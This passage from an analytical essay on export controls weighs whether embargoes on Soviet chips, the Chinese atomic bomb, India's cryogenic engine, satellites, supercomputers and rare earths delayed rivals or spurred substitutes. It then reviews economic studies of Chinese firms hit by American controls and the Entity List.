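Mountain's figure for 1978 is less than half the Defense Department's figure for only a few years earlier. In the mid-1980s the Defense Department's and the CIA's estimates differed by at least two years and perhaps five. Some of the disagreement may come from measuring different things, since a lead in laboratory designs can differ from a lead in mass production. The estimators also had an interest in the results, because Mountain was judging his own programme and the Defense Department wanted tighter controls. The estimates of the lead are too far apart to show whether the embargo added two years to it or none.

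### The embargo or the planned economy?

The Soviet lag included the time needed to get a new chip, copy it and spread it through factories. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the embargo delayed getting the chip by two years, copying it took four and spreading it took three. The embargo would then directly account for only two years of a nine-year lag. If those steps instead took five, two and two years, the lag would still be nine years, but the embargo would account for five of them. The CIA's estimate of eight or nine years is consistent with both cases.

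Industries that could buy from the West give a rough way to separate the embargo's effect from other causes of the Soviet lag in chips. OTA found that Western equipment and technology had helped the Soviet chemical and motor vehicle industries grow. Yet in most industries that received a lot of Western technology, the gap with the West had not narrowed much in fifteen years. If Soviet industry lagged even where it could import, its lag in chips does not prove that the embargo worked. The comparison is loose, because chips change faster than chemicals and may depend more on foreign machines.

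The planned economy explains much of this failure. Installing an unfamiliar machine put a factory manager's production quota at risk, and he had no competitors to fear if he kept the old one. Factories also had few direct links with one another through which new methods could spread. Merton cites a 1975 survey that found 85 per cent of Soviet design offices still copying designs by hand with tracing paper, years after Xerox had sold the Soviet Union 4,000 photocopiers. In the chemical industry, plant managers made British suppliers rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it specified using both hands and turning the valve three times anticlockwise.

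OTA also suggested that imports may have widened the gap in some industries, because Soviet enterprises bought Western technology instead of developing their own. If so, a tighter embargo might have forced the Soviet Union to innovate more, and a looser one might have kept it dependent.

Still, there is evidence that the embargo did some harm. Philip Hanson, who studied Soviet purchases of Western technology, concluded that it was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development. The military had first claim on money, equipment and talented scientists, and it was reasonably good at innovation. It could therefore use Western machines better than civilian industry could, and the embargo may have hurt it more. For Merton, the strongest indirect evidence is how hard the Soviet government lobbied against the controls. The thousand agents are further evidence, since a government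 would not spend so much to obtain things it could easily make.

OTA's *Technology and East-West Trade* (1983) reported that there were few Western technologies the Soviet Union could not have produced itself, given more time. It argued that controls succeeded to the extent that they made the Soviet Union spend more time, money and effort to obtain technology. The embargo very probably met that modest standard, but nobody has shown how large the extra burden was, or whether it was worth what the controls cost the West.

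### Why the partners quarrelled

The worst dispute concerned a pipeline to carry gas from western Siberia to Western Europe. European and Japanese companies were supplying most of the equipment. West Germany, France and Italy wanted the gas and the orders, but President Reagan opposed the project. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in 1981, the United States imposed sanctions on Poland and the Soviet Union. In June 1982 it extended its ban on oil and gas equipment to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign firms using American technology under licence, even for contracts they had already signed.

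European governments told their companies to ignore the ban and deliver the equipment, and the United States then imposed sanctions on several of them. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister and usually a close ally of Reagan, said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." Reagan had also lifted an embargo on American grain, the one export in which the United States dominated the Soviet market, and Europeans asked why they should give up their own main exports. The United States withdrew the controls in November 1982, after its allies agreed to joint studies of trade with the Soviet Union.

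Some claimed that the ban on equipment for the Soviet gas pipeline delayed it significantly, but others doubted this. OTA counted five justifications for the policy: to protest against martial law, keep Western Europe from depending on Soviet gas, hurt the Soviet economy, protest against forced labour on the pipeline, and deny Moscow foreign currency. Ending martial law would have met only the first aim, so Soviet leaders could not tell what would end the sanctions. The quarrel over the policy may have benefited them more than the equipment would have.

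CoCom had not agreed to the pipeline ban, so the dispute is weaker evidence against CoCom than it first appears. Twenty years earlier, the United States had also gone beyond what its allies had accepted when it tried to stop sales of large steel pipe for a Soviet oil pipeline. It sought that embargo through NATO because it knew Britain would refuse in CoCom. West German firms cancelled their contracts, but Britain, Italy and Japan sold similar pipe, and the embargo delayed the pipeline by only a year.

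Within the agreed limits, members found CoCom useful for their own reasons. In interviews for *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, some West German officials said it kept Japan vigilant, and a French official called it a useful brake on technology transfer. The list also gave Japan a convenient reason to refuse Soviet or Chinese requests for sensitive goods. The same officials complained about American delays. CoCom's rules called for an answer to an exception request within 18 days, but the American review often took longer, and some allies suspected Washington was holding up their companies' sales to help its own. Still, because decisions had to be unanimous, no member could impose controls that the others would not accept. This made the list narrower but gave members less reason to leave.

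West German officials expected CoCom to collapse if it became a formal organisation, because governments would have to defend the embargo in their parliaments. Kevin Wolf and Emily Weinstein have proposed a successor aimed at Russia, China and other authoritarian states, arguing that common rules would make controls more consistent and easier to enforce. *Hard Then, Harder Now* objects, on similar grounds, that a formal body would force countries that trade heavily with China to choose sides in public, and that some, such as South Korea, might refuse to join.

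### How China differs as a target

Trade with the Soviet bloc never exceeded about 10 per cent of CoCom countries' total trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, all of which matter to the chip supply chain. China can also retaliate, for example by withholding critical minerals. The Soviet army threatened most CoCom members directly, while the Netherlands, which controls the most advanced lithography machines, faces no comparable threat from China.

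The United States also has no CoCom to work through. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced it in 1996, includes Russia, is not aimed at any particular country and lets each member decide what to sell. Washington has therefore negotiated with governments one at a time. When it announced its chip controls before its partners had announced theirs, Chinese companies used the interval to stockpile chips, machines and chemicals. But the United States has more power over foreign companies than it had in 1982, because nearly every chip factory uses American tools or software. It can threaten to use this power against allies that refuse to cooperate, but they might defy it, as European governments did in the pipeline dispute.

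China differs most from the Soviet Union in how well it can use the technology it gets. Chinese companies compete with one another and sell to the world, and they have absorbed foreign technology well enough to supply about 80 per cent of the world's exported solar cells. They are therefore likelier than Soviet enterprises were to replace what a foreign supplier withholds, but they also lose more when they cannot buy it. The economist Morris Bornstein concluded in 1985 that Western technology had brought the Soviet Union only modest gains in productivity, so withholding it can have deprived Soviet industry of only modest gains. A Chinese chipmaker that cannot buy a machine loses output it would have produced. The Soviet case cannot show whether that loss outweighs the incentive to build a replacement, because Soviet industry was bad at both using foreign machines and replacing them.

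## When have embargoed countries built the thing themselves?

The Soviet Union spent decades copying Western chips and never caught up, but other countries have replaced what a foreign power withheld from them. Six cases often come up in arguments about whether embargoes backfire: French cotton, the Chinese atomic bomb, an Indian rocket engine, satellites for China, a Chinese supercomputer and rare earths. In some of them the embargoed country built the item itself, while in others a company in a third country built it or customers learned to use less of it.

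### A blockade that protected French cotton

Napoleon wanted to ruin British trade, but he could not blockade Britain's ports because it had twice as many warships as France. In 1806 he closed the ports of continental Europe to British goods instead. Cotton yarn was one of Britain's main exports to northern Europe, so the blockade sheltered French spinners from their strongest competitor. Napoleon did not intend this, and he disliked the French cotton industry because it depended on imported fibre. Britain also tried to keep its spinning technology from rivals, banning the export of spinning machines and the emigration of skilled workers until 1843.

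French spinners were far behind the British. In 1790 France had about 900 spinning jennies, early machines that spun several threads at once, while Britain had about 18,000. When the blockade began, machine-spun yarn cost at least twice as much in Paris as in London.

Réka Juhász's *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (2018) measures the blockade's effect with a difference-in-differences comparison of French regions, all of which were hit, but some much harder than others. French troops could close the North Sea coast, but Britain held Gibraltar and Malta, and a Spanish revolt in 1808 opened a land route over the Pyrenees. Smuggled yarn therefore reached southern France by much the same routes as before, while yarn for the north had to take long detours. An earlier version of the paper (Juhász, 2015) estimates that the average region's effective distance from London, measured in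 kilometres of overland travel, rose from 379 to 1,055.

Between 1803 and 1812 the number of mechanical spindles in the French Empire rose from 380,000 to about 1.4 million. The growth was concentrated in the north, while firms near the Spanish border went bankrupt. A general northern boom is unlikely to explain this, because wool and leather, which Britain traded less and where machines had not changed, showed no such pattern. Each extra spindle that a region had in 1812 because of the Napoleonic blockade led to two or three more in 1840 and five or six in 1887.

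France became a net exporter of cotton goods by the end of the blockade, but its industry never caught up with Britain's. The economic history blogger pseudoerasmus (2016), in *The Napoleonic blockade & the infant industry argument*, points out that France banned British textiles until 1860. In the late 1850s, French spinners produced about 40 per cent as much per worker as British spinners, and French cotton cost about 25 per cent more. He suspects that the long protection helped keep the industry backward. Juhász replied that it was hard to see how France would otherwise have moved into factory production so early. Both could be right if the blockade created a large industry and later bans let it stay inefficient.

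The technology was also easy for French spinners to adopt. A jenny cost about seven weeks of a spinner's wages. Before the Revolution, the French government had paid at least 100 foreign workers to build machines, and one entrepreneur in Toulouse had hired 12 engineers from Britain to set up a mill. France therefore had many of the skills it needed before the blockade brought customers to its spinners. In an interview with the American Economic Association (2017), Juhász warned that protecting an infant industry really works only for countries behind the technological frontier, since they can learn methods that are already known.

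### Help withdrawn before the work was finished

China's atomic bomb program began with foreign help. In *Between Aid and Restriction*, Shen and Xia (2012) use Chinese and Russian archives to explain why the Soviet Union gave that help and then stopped. In 1954 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to help China with peaceful nuclear energy because he wanted Mao's support in the power struggle after Stalin's death. In 1957, after Mao backed him against rivals in his own party, he extended the help to weapons. Soviet specialists worked on uranium enrichment, plutonium, warhead design and missiles, and the Soviet Union promised a model bomb for teaching.

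In the summer of 1958 China shelled the island of Jinmen, off Taiwan, without consulting Moscow, and Khrushchev began to fear that Mao was too belligerent to be trusted with nuclear weapons. He withheld a model bomb from China in June 1959, and the last Soviet nuclear specialists had left by August 1960. Many projects stalled because equipment had not arrived, designs were incomplete or nobody in China knew how to finish them. Yet China tested a bomb on 16 October 1964, just over four years after the specialists left.

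China could not buy a bomb elsewhere, but it could draw on foreign training and Soviet aid. According to the Nuclear Museum, the physicist Qian Sanqiang returned to Beijing in 1948 after more than a decade in France with the nuclear scientists Frédéric and Irène Joliot-Curie. Time's *Red China Fateful Firecracker*, published after China's first nuclear test, credited Western-trained scientists along with what Soviet aid had left behind: working uranium mines, at least four reactors and many trained technicians. Most experts, it reported, thought China might not be ready for a second test for more than two years, but China held one seven months after the first.

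American intelligence had also misjudged China's first bomb. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, officials expected China to use plutonium and were startled to find highly enriched uranium. They did not believe the enrichment plant at Lanzhou had operated long enough to produce it. The United States misjudged a programme it was watching closely, so estimates of how long an embargo will delay a rival should have wide margins of error.

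Shen and Xia conclude that the Soviet withdrawal may have slowed China considerably but did not weaken Mao's determination, and may have strengthened it. The withdrawal failed to keep China from getting the bomb, but it probably did not backfire, because China would very likely have tested sooner with the model bomb and the specialists. Khrushchev had already supplied the parts of the programme that were hardest to start, so stopping could delay the bomb but not prevent it. He also lost influence over the programme and the surplus uranium that China had agreed to sell to the Soviet Union.

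India lost its foreign help at a much earlier stage. In 1991 the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) agreed to buy cryogenic rocket stages, and the technology to make them, from Russia's Glavkosmos. A cryogenic engine burns liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen, which give more thrust per kilogram than other propellants but must stay extremely cold. India needed one to put heavy communications satellites into high orbits. In 1992 the United States imposed sanctions on both organisations, arguing that the deal broke the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among supplier countries to limit the spread of missiles. Indian officials replied that such an engine was poorly suited to weapons because crews must fill it with supercold fuel shortly before launch.

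In 1993 Russia gave in and agreed to sell India seven finished rocket stages but not the technology to make them. ISRO started its own project in 1994 and flew its rocket with Russian stages from 2001. The first flight with an Indian engine failed in April 2010, and the second succeeded in January 2014, about twenty years after Russia's refusal. The Indian engine was roughly as powerful as the Russian one ISRO had modelled it on.

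The embargo caused only part of the twenty-year delay. In 1994 Indian police arrested Nambi Narayanan, who led ISRO's cryogenic work, on spying charges that investigators later found to be false. The Russian stages may have made the work less urgent, although they also let ISRO test the rest of its rocket while it waited. Even with Russia's drawings, ISRO would have needed years to learn how to build the engine. Still, India took about five times as long as China did, on a less demanding programme, which suggests that Soviet training and equipment had helped China a great deal.

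The United States lost little by blocking the sale. Russia lost its fee for the technology, but Washington compensated it with access to the commercial satellite launch market and a place in the space station project. This form of denial is unusual because the United States persuaded the only willing seller by offering it something more valuable than the sale.

### Satellites without American parts

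American satellite makers used Chinese rockets in the 1990s because the rockets were cheap. After several launches failed, engineers from American companies helped investigate, and Congress suspected that their advice had helped China improve its rockets and therefore its missiles. From March 1999 a new law treated commercial satellites as munitions. The rules also covered European satellites containing American parts, and since the United States did not sell munitions to China, Chinese rockets could no longer launch these satellites.

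The French company Alcatel, whose satellite business later became part of Thales Alenia Space, responded by designing a satellite without the controlled American parts. A Chinese rocket launched the first one in April 2005, six years after the rule took effect, and more followed, including one for the European operator Eutelsat in 2011. This was a much smaller task than building a satellite industry, because Alcatel already built good satellites and had to replace only those parts.

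The replacement of American parts was less complete than Alcatel's successor, Thales Alenia Space, believed. The State Department found that an American supplier, Aeroflex, had wrongly classified some of its parts as uncontrolled, and that some of these were used in satellites launched in China. The company then stopped offering the product. American rules could still apply to a satellite designed to avoid them.

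American manufacturers' share of world satellite sales fell after 1999, and the industry blamed the export rules. The rules were probably part of the cause, since foreign buyers complained about licensing delays even when China had nothing to do with the sale. But the collapse of the telecommunications boom in 2000 and 2001 also cut orders, and European manufacturers were growing stronger anyway. By 2013 the United States had concluded that treating every satellite as a weapon cost its own industry too much. It changed the law that year so that most commercial satellites could leave the munitions list, but it kept the ban on exports to China.

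The rule did stop China from learning from American engineers after failed launches. This was the purpose of the law, and the sales figures don't measure it. The rule mainly hurt sales to other countries, and a narrower one might have avoided much of that harm.

### A supercomputer that was already on the way

In 2013 China's Tianhe-2, which used 48,000 Intel accelerator chips, became the world's fastest supercomputer. Its builders planned to triple its speed with newer Intel chips. In early 2015 the United States put the university that built it and three supercomputing centres on the Entity List, citing work on nuclear weapons, and Intel did not get a licence for the upgrade. In June 2016 China unveiled a faster machine, the Sunway TaihuLight, which ran on Chinese processors. Many commentators described it as China's answer to the ban.

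The timing makes that doubtful. Designing a processor, manufacturing it and building a machine with 40,960 of them takes years, and an earlier processor from the same family had powered a Chinese supercomputer in 2011. The TaihuLight was also in a centre in Wuxi that was not on the 2015 list. The refusal may have brought the project more money and attention, but work on it had almost certainly already begun.

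Tianhe-2, the supercomputer that lost access to Intel chips, is the better measure of substitution. The National University of Defense Technology designed its own accelerator for the machine, and the upgraded version appeared in the world ranking in June 2018, about three years later than its builders had planned. Besides delaying this one upgrade, the ban cost Intel a large order and gave a Chinese design team a guaranteed customer.

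On the standard test, which rewards raw arithmetic, TaihuLight ran at 93 petaflops (93 million billion calculations a second), nearly three times Tianhe-2's speed. But it was about a third slower than Tianhe-2 on a test that requires the processors to fetch data from memory constantly, as many scientific programs do. Jack Dongarra, a computer scientist who helps compile the supercomputer ranking, reported in 2016 that it reached only 0.3 per cent of its theoretical speed on that test. Its designers had given it very fast arithmetic and comparatively weak memory, which was enough to win the ranking and do some important scientific work but made the machine harder to use.

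### Using less of what China withheld

The rare earths are 17 metals used in strong magnets, catalysts and lamps. Most are fairly common in the ground, but they occur together, are hard to separate and are toxic to process. China mined 98 per cent of the world's supply in 2009. In July 2010 it cut its export quota for the second half of the year by 72 per cent, and that September, during a quarrel with Japan over a fishing boat, reports emerged that it had stopped all shipments to Japan. Prices rose 10- to 45-fold, depending on the metal. The United States, Japan, the European Union and Canada challenged the quotas at the World Trade Organization, which ruled against China in 2014, and China ended them in 2015.

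New mines were slow to open. The Australian company Lynas opened a processing plant in Malaysia in 2013, six years after winning approval for it. The Mountain Pass mine in California reopened in 2015 and soon closed when its owner went bankrupt. It restarted in 2018 with a Chinese company as a minority shareholder. These ventures had to compete with Chinese producers again once the quotas ended.

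Customers adapted faster than miners did. Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025), in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, explain why this is likely when an input is hard to replace. Suppose a motor maker spends 1 dollar on rare earths for every motor. If a restriction raises the price tenfold and the maker can only halve the amount it uses, it spends 5 dollars. An invention that halves the metal needed per motor would save 50 cents a motor before the restriction and 2.50 dollars after it. If the maker could easily have switched to another metal, its spending on rare earths would have fallen, and so would the reward for using less of them.

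To test this, Alfaro and colleagues scored each manufacturing industry by how much rare earth it used and how hard those metals were to replace. They used a language model to pick out patents that reduced the need for rare earths. Outside China, an industry one standard deviation more exposed than average had about 7 per cent more such patents after 2010, and its exports grew 0.35 percentage points a year faster. Neither effect appeared within China, where the metals stayed plentiful. One Korean company, for example, patented a position sensor that needed no rare earth magnet, citing the price rise.

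Growing demand for electric cars and wind turbines could also explain the rise in patents in these industries. The study controls for each industry's total patenting, and the surge faded after the quotas ended in 2015, which fits a price shock better than a lasting shift to clean energy. But comparing exposed industries with less exposed ones shows only that the exposed ones grew faster, not whether other countries gained overall. In the study's economic model, other countries still lose slightly, though innovation removes almost all of what would have been a large loss, and China keeps a modest gain.

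China's restriction was meant to favour Chinese manufacturers and therefore backfired, though it did little harm to China as a whole. It also left China's chokepoint in place, because inventions that reduce the need for rare earths do not create new processing plants. China still processes about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, which allowed it to impose new controls in 2025.

### The six cases side by side

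| Case | Item withheld, and by whom | Other suppliers | Time to a substitute | Quality of the substitute | Loss to the denying state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French cotton, 1803–1813 | British yarn, by France itself; machines and skilled workers, by Britain | Smugglers, mostly through the south | Nine years for a 3.7-fold rise in spindles | Usable, but still dearer than British goods in the 1850s | Britain's exports to northern Europe fell by about two-thirds at the lowest point |
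| Chinese atomic bomb, 1959–1964 | Model bomb, equipment and specialists, by the Soviet Union | None for the bomb; scientists trained in the West | Four years after the last specialists left | Exploded at the first attempt | Influence over the programme and a supply of uranium |
| Indian cryogenic engine, 1993–2014 | Technology, by Russia under American pressure | Russia, for finished stages only | About 20 years | About equal to the Russian engine | Russia's technology fee, which the United States made up for; little for the United States |
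| Satellites for China, 1999–2005 | Satellites with American parts, by the United States | European manufacturers | Six years | Good enough to sell, though some controlled parts remained | Sales of satellites and parts, by a disputed amount |
| Chinese supercomputers, 2015–2018 | Intel accelerators, by the United States | Chinese designers already at work | One year for the TaihuLight, which predated the ban; about three for the blocked upgrade | Fastest at arithmetic, weak at memory-heavy work | A large order for Intel |
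| Rare earths, 2010–2015 | Metals, by China | A few mines, slow to open | One or two years for the first designs that used less; three or more for new plants | Partial | Some pricing power and its manufacturers' expected advantage |

The times in the table measure different things. China's time runs from the loss of its advisers to one working bomb, while France's runs from a small spinning industry to a large one. The French case is also weaker evidence about denial than its fame suggests, because France shut out the British goods itself. It tests whether protection can build an industry, which is one way denial can speed up a rival, but the French spinners did not lose a key input they could not make.

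### Encryption and Russia

Denial failed quickly with encryption software, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition, so Netscape, maker of the leading web browser, gave foreign customers a version whose keys had only 40 bits, or about a trillion possibilities. In 1995 a French student broke one of these keys in eight days on borrowed computers. Foreigners could already get stronger protection from PGP, a program released in 1991 by the American engineer Philip Zimmermann, which anyone with a copy could duplicate for free. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 1996 National Academies report, which warned that the controls could "stimulate the growth of significant foreign competition". The United States dropped most of the controls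 in 2000.

By contrast, Egorov and others found that export bans reduced Russian imports and hurt Russian firms after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Their work, cited by Liu and colleagues, combined customs records with company accounts. It did not measure innovation, so it does not show whether Russian firms began developing replacements. Liu and colleagues also cite a study by Nigmatulina, who found that Russian firms under sanctions after 2014 did better than before because the government subsidised them. A firm can therefore grow under sanctions without developing replacements if the state covers its losses. Taxpayers and the firms that did not receive the subsidies bear the cost.

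### Why failures are missing from the record

The six cases cannot show how often denial leads to substitution. Historians and commentators choose cases like these because somebody eventually built the missing item, which creates selection bias.

Embargoed countries can seem to build substitutes far more often than they do, because successes are better remembered than failures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there have been 40 embargoes on advanced technology and that the target built a good substitute within ten years in 10 of them. Writers remember 9 of the 10 successes, because a new bomb or rocket makes the news, but only 3 of the 30 failures. A reader who knows only those 12 cases will conclude that substitution succeeds 75 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 25 per cent.

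Iran's continuing lack of a good airliner of its own is the kind of successful denial that gets forgotten, because no dramatic event made it famous. Iran has had little access to new Western aircraft since its revolution in 1979, so it had a strong reason to build its own. It assembled a small Ukrainian-designed airliner under licence, but one crashed in Tehran in 2014, and Iranian airlines still depend on old Western aircraft and parts bought through intermediaries.

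Careful studies more often cover the countries best able to build substitutes, because those countries tend to have large economies and good records. Liu and colleagues note that countries under export controls, such as North Korea and Iran, often publish too little data for researchers to see how their firms responded.

The date of a study also affects its conclusions. An analyst would have counted India's cryogenic engine as a success for denial in 2009, when ISRO had worked on it for fifteen years without a flight, but as a failure in 2014. Some embargoes that look successful today may yet fail, which biases the record in the opposite direction from forgotten failures to build a substitute. Nobody knows which bias is larger, but a list of famous substitutes is a poor basis for estimating a country's odds of building one.

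### What the successful substitutes had in common

The clearest pattern is that those who built substitutes fastest had a head start. French spinners had British designs and some British engineers. China had Soviet-built facilities and Soviet-trained staff, Alcatel already made satellites, and the designers of the TaihuLight had built processors for years. India started with the least and took the longest. A state can therefore predict an embargo's success better from what the rival already knows than from how much the rival wants the technology.

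Substitution was also easier when the target needed few copies and its government would pay almost any price. China needed only one bomb to show that it had the capability, India needed a rocket stage every year or two, and one supercomputer was enough to lead the world ranking. Unit cost and reliability mattered much less than they would to a company selling millions of units. Substitutes did worse when they had to compete in an open market. French cloth relied on a ban on British textiles for decades after the blockade, and the owner of Mountain Pass went bankrupt. These cases support a point Park concedes about his model of a chip embargo, that a better supplier may drive newcomers out when it returns.

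Other suppliers could either help or weaken a country's effort to build its own version. China could buy good satellites from European makers while it developed its own. Russian stages let India keep launching, but may have slowed work on India's own engine. Neither result is good for a state that wants to deny the item altogether, but a state that mainly fears a new domestic industry might prefer its rival to keep buying from a third country.

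Substitution was much more common in these cases than backfire, since China probably got its bomb, and India its engine, later than they would have with foreign help. The best evidence for backfire comes from French cotton and rare earths, and it concerns particular industries. These are also the only two cases in which researchers compared places or industries hit hard by the restriction with others hit less. No such comparison exists for the bomb, the rocket engine, the satellites or the supercomputer, so nobody can separate what the embargo caused from what the head start would have produced anyway.

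## What do studies of sanctioned firms show about innovation?

Economists have compared Chinese firms hit by recent American controls with similar firms that were not, a comparison that the cases of the bomb and the rocket engine lack. Their results conflict. After the United States restricted certain goods in 2007, Chinese firms that imported them spent more on research and filed more patents. Among firms that the United States later put on the Entity List, one study finds fewer and weaker patents, others find more patents, and another finds no change in research spending. The most consistent result is that Chinese firms that make the withheld goods or develop the technology behind them usually became more inventive.

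Huawei's research spending does not by itself show what the sanctions did, because it was growing faster before them. *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) reports that the company spent 101.5 billion yuan on research in 2018, the year before the United States put it on the Entity List, and 161.5 billion in 2022, even though the sanctions cut its sales. That is growth of about 12 per cent a year, compared with about 19 per cent a year between 2015 and 2018.

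Most of these studies use difference-in-differences, as Juhász did for French cotton. Suppose, with invented numbers, that restricted firms raised their research spending from 10 million yuan to 16 million, while similar unrestricted firms raised theirs from 8 million to 12 million. The increases are 6 million and 4 million, so the estimated effect of the restriction is 2 million yuan. This estimate is correct only if spending in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the restriction. Researchers can check whether the two groups followed similar trends before the restriction, but not whether those trends would have stayed similar without it.

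### The 2007 rule on goods

In June 2007 BIS began to require a licence for certain dual-use exports to China if the exporter knew, or should have known, that the buyer would put them to military use. A July 2006 draft covered 77 categories of goods. After companies commented, officials considered how useful each category was to a military, how much of it the United States exported and whether other countries sold it. They kept 59 categories.

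Liu and colleagues studied about 10,000 Chinese manufacturers between 2000 and 2013. They compared firms that had imported at least one of the 59 restricted goods before 2007 with firms that had imported only goods in the 18 categories dropped from the draft. Officials had thought both sets of goods important enough to include in the draft, so the two groups of importers should resemble each other more than either resembles ordinary Chinese manufacturers.

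The rule formally covered only military uses, but it cut trade much more widely. Many American exporters could not tell which customers had links to the Chinese military, so they stopped selling to those they were unsure about. Affected firms' imports of the restricted goods from the United States fell by 89.5 per cent relative to the comparison firms. Their imports of the same goods from the whole world fell by 55.4 per cent, so other countries did not make up the loss.

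Relative to the comparison firms, affected firms then increased their research spending by 49.1 per cent, their patent applications by 41.3 per cent and the number of inventors named on their applications by 30.4 per cent. Patents related to the restricted goods rose by 65.1 per cent and other patents by 41.6 per cent, so the firms were not only trying to copy the restricted goods. Private firms accounted for most of the increase, although the sample contained too few state-owned firms to show clearly how those firms responded. Firms that had already applied for patents responded more strongly than those that had not.

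These percentages start from a low base. In an average year before 2007, only about 12 per cent of the firms applied for a patent. A 41 per cent increase is roughly one extra application a year for every ten firms. The affected firms also shrank slightly, with sales down 3.4 per cent and capital down 5.7 per cent.

The strongest response came from Chinese companies that sold the restricted goods to affected firms. Liu and colleagues identified these suppliers from tax invoices and compared 1,321 of them with 677 suppliers of the dropped goods. The first group's patents related to the restricted goods rose by 361 per cent, while their other patents hardly changed. The base was again tiny. Every hundred of these suppliers together filed about two related patents a year before the increase and about nine after it.

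The invoices exist only from 2014, so the study identifies suppliers seven years after the rule and assumes that they were already suppliers before it. Some may have won their customers because they learned to make the restricted goods after the rule. Including these companies would exaggerate how strongly existing suppliers responded, although they would still be examples of Chinese firms learning to make the goods.

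To check their results, Liu and colleagues matched each affected firm with a comparison firm of similar size, growth and research history. Patents still rose, but the increase in research spending was no longer statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain it. A second method, which drops every firm with incomplete records, gave estimates of similar size but with much more uncertainty. Patents related to the restricted goods rose significantly in every version. Since 2008, Chinese law has barred patents on technology already known anywhere in the world. So to check whether firms were merely copying foreign designs, Liu and colleagues counted only invention patents that the Chinese patent office later granted, and these rose too.

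The comparison is still imperfect because the restricted and dropped goods came from partly different industries. Electrical machinery, which includes chips, was the largest group among the restricted goods, while optical and surgical instruments were prominent among the dropped ones. In 2006 China had also begun a fifteen-year science programme that prioritised electronics. If that programme helped importers of electrical parts more than importers of instruments, some of its effect would be wrongly attributed to the American rule. Liu and colleagues adjusted for each industry's trade and tariffs, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

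### Firms on the Entity List

After 2018 the United States relied much more on restricting named firms. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) counts no more than 25 Chinese additions to the Entity List in any year before 2018 and an average of 140 a year since. For most listed Chinese firms, officials presume that they will refuse an exporter's licence application.

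*Technological Decoupling* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024), a World Bank working paper, identifies 182 firms by searching an international patent database for Chinese organisations on the list. Before 2018 these firms filed far more patents than other Chinese firms, so a simple comparison would be misleading. The paper therefore matches firms listed between 2013 and 2019 with unlisted firms in the same sector that had a similar patent history.

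Listed firms filed 9.9 per cent fewer patents than their matches. The gap was 14.0 per cent when Cao and colleagues weighted each patent by its quality, measured by how often later patents cited it within three years, compared with similar patents.

The loss came entirely from firms that had worked with inventors in the United States before they were listed. Among listed firms without American co-inventors, patenting did not fall, and by some measures it rose. After listing, firms worked with fewer American inventors and slightly fewer European ones, but with more from Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Hong Kong. This suggests that losing contact with skilled people did more damage than losing parts, as one would expect if much of the loss was tacit knowledge.

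But the China Initiative, a campaign of prosecutions for trade secret theft and economic espionage that the US Justice Department launched in 2018, also discouraged such collaboration. Other research links it to a drop in publications by Chinese scientists who had worked with Americans. Cao and colleagues allowed for changes that affected a whole sector in a given year, but the equation they give for this test has no separate term for unlisted firms with American co-inventors. If those firms also patented less because of the campaign, the estimated effect of the Entity List would include part of a general decline in cooperation.

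Total patents fell less at sanctioned firms in the top tenth of their industry by patent stock, and at those in sectors where China was already close to the American level. In the historical cases, too, countries with a head start replaced the missing item fastest. The list did the most harm to firms that were further behind, which is an awkward result for a government that wants to slow its most capable rivals.

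Cao and colleagues also studied firms that were not on the list. In 40 technology fields where listed firms were leading inventors, unlisted Chinese firms also patented less, though their decline was slightly smaller than that of the listed firms. Patenting also fell in downstream fields, which build on those 40, but rose modestly in upstream fields, whose inventions the 40 use. For a chipmaker, customers would be downstream and the makers of its materials and tools upstream.

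### Research budgets, revenue and suppliers

Several smaller studies use publicly traded Chinese companies, because these must publish their accounts. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment*, found that being put on the Entity List raised manufacturers' research spending relative to firm size by 16.58 per cent in the following year. They attribute this to government subsidies, changes in inventories and a greater willingness to take risks. But the extra research had little effect on the firms' innovation output, or even reduced it.

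Research intensity can rise without any extra research. Suppose a firm with assets of 100 million yuan spends 6 million a year on research, an intensity of 6 per cent. If sanctions force it to sell 10 million yuan of assets and its research budget stays the same, its intensity rises to 6.7 per cent. A researcher looking only at the ratio would report an increase of about 11 per cent.

Hayakawa and Yang think something like this explains part of the earlier findings. They studied publicly traded manufacturing and information technology firms from 2015 to 2022 and matched each sanctioned firm with a similar one, because the United States tends to list productive firms that already receive large subsidies. Research spending did not change significantly. Total assets fell by about 6 per cent in the first year, although this result disappeared with a different estimator. Hu and colleagues also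 tested research spending and found an increase, but Hayakawa and Yang object that Hu's team did not account for how the United States chooses its targets.

Government subsidies to sanctioned firms rose by about 23 per cent. They went mainly to firms whose licence applications faced a presumption of denial from American officials. Firms whose applications were reviewed case by case built up their inventories instead, probably because they expected a stricter rule later. Both responses could have kept research budgets steady for a while. Hayakawa and Yang doubt that the Chinese government can afford to keep subsidising these firms as the list grows.

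Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025), in *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, reached the opposite conclusion from similar data. They studied publicly traded firms from 2017 to 2022 and found that patent applications and research spending both rose after listing, mainly in firms that faced strong competition and high costs. A news report by Chen, *US sanctions boost China's R&D investment and output in some hi-tech fields*, describes a Chinese study of nearly 1,000 companies between 2010 and 2020 that found a 52.9 per cent rise in research investment. The study also found that innovation had become much more expensive, so it did not increase in proportion to spending.

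Albertson and colleagues compared the finances of 149 sanctioned firms with those of a much larger group of unsanctioned ones between 2012 and 2024. They included privately owned firms, which stock market studies miss. On average, sanctions cut revenue by 58 per cent, employment by 33 per cent and total assets by 36 per cent. The revenue loss grew from about 35 per cent in the first year to 82 per cent in the fifth. Sanctions did not significantly change the ratio that indicates whether a firm can meet its debts, so firms seem to have shrunk without becoming more likely to fail.

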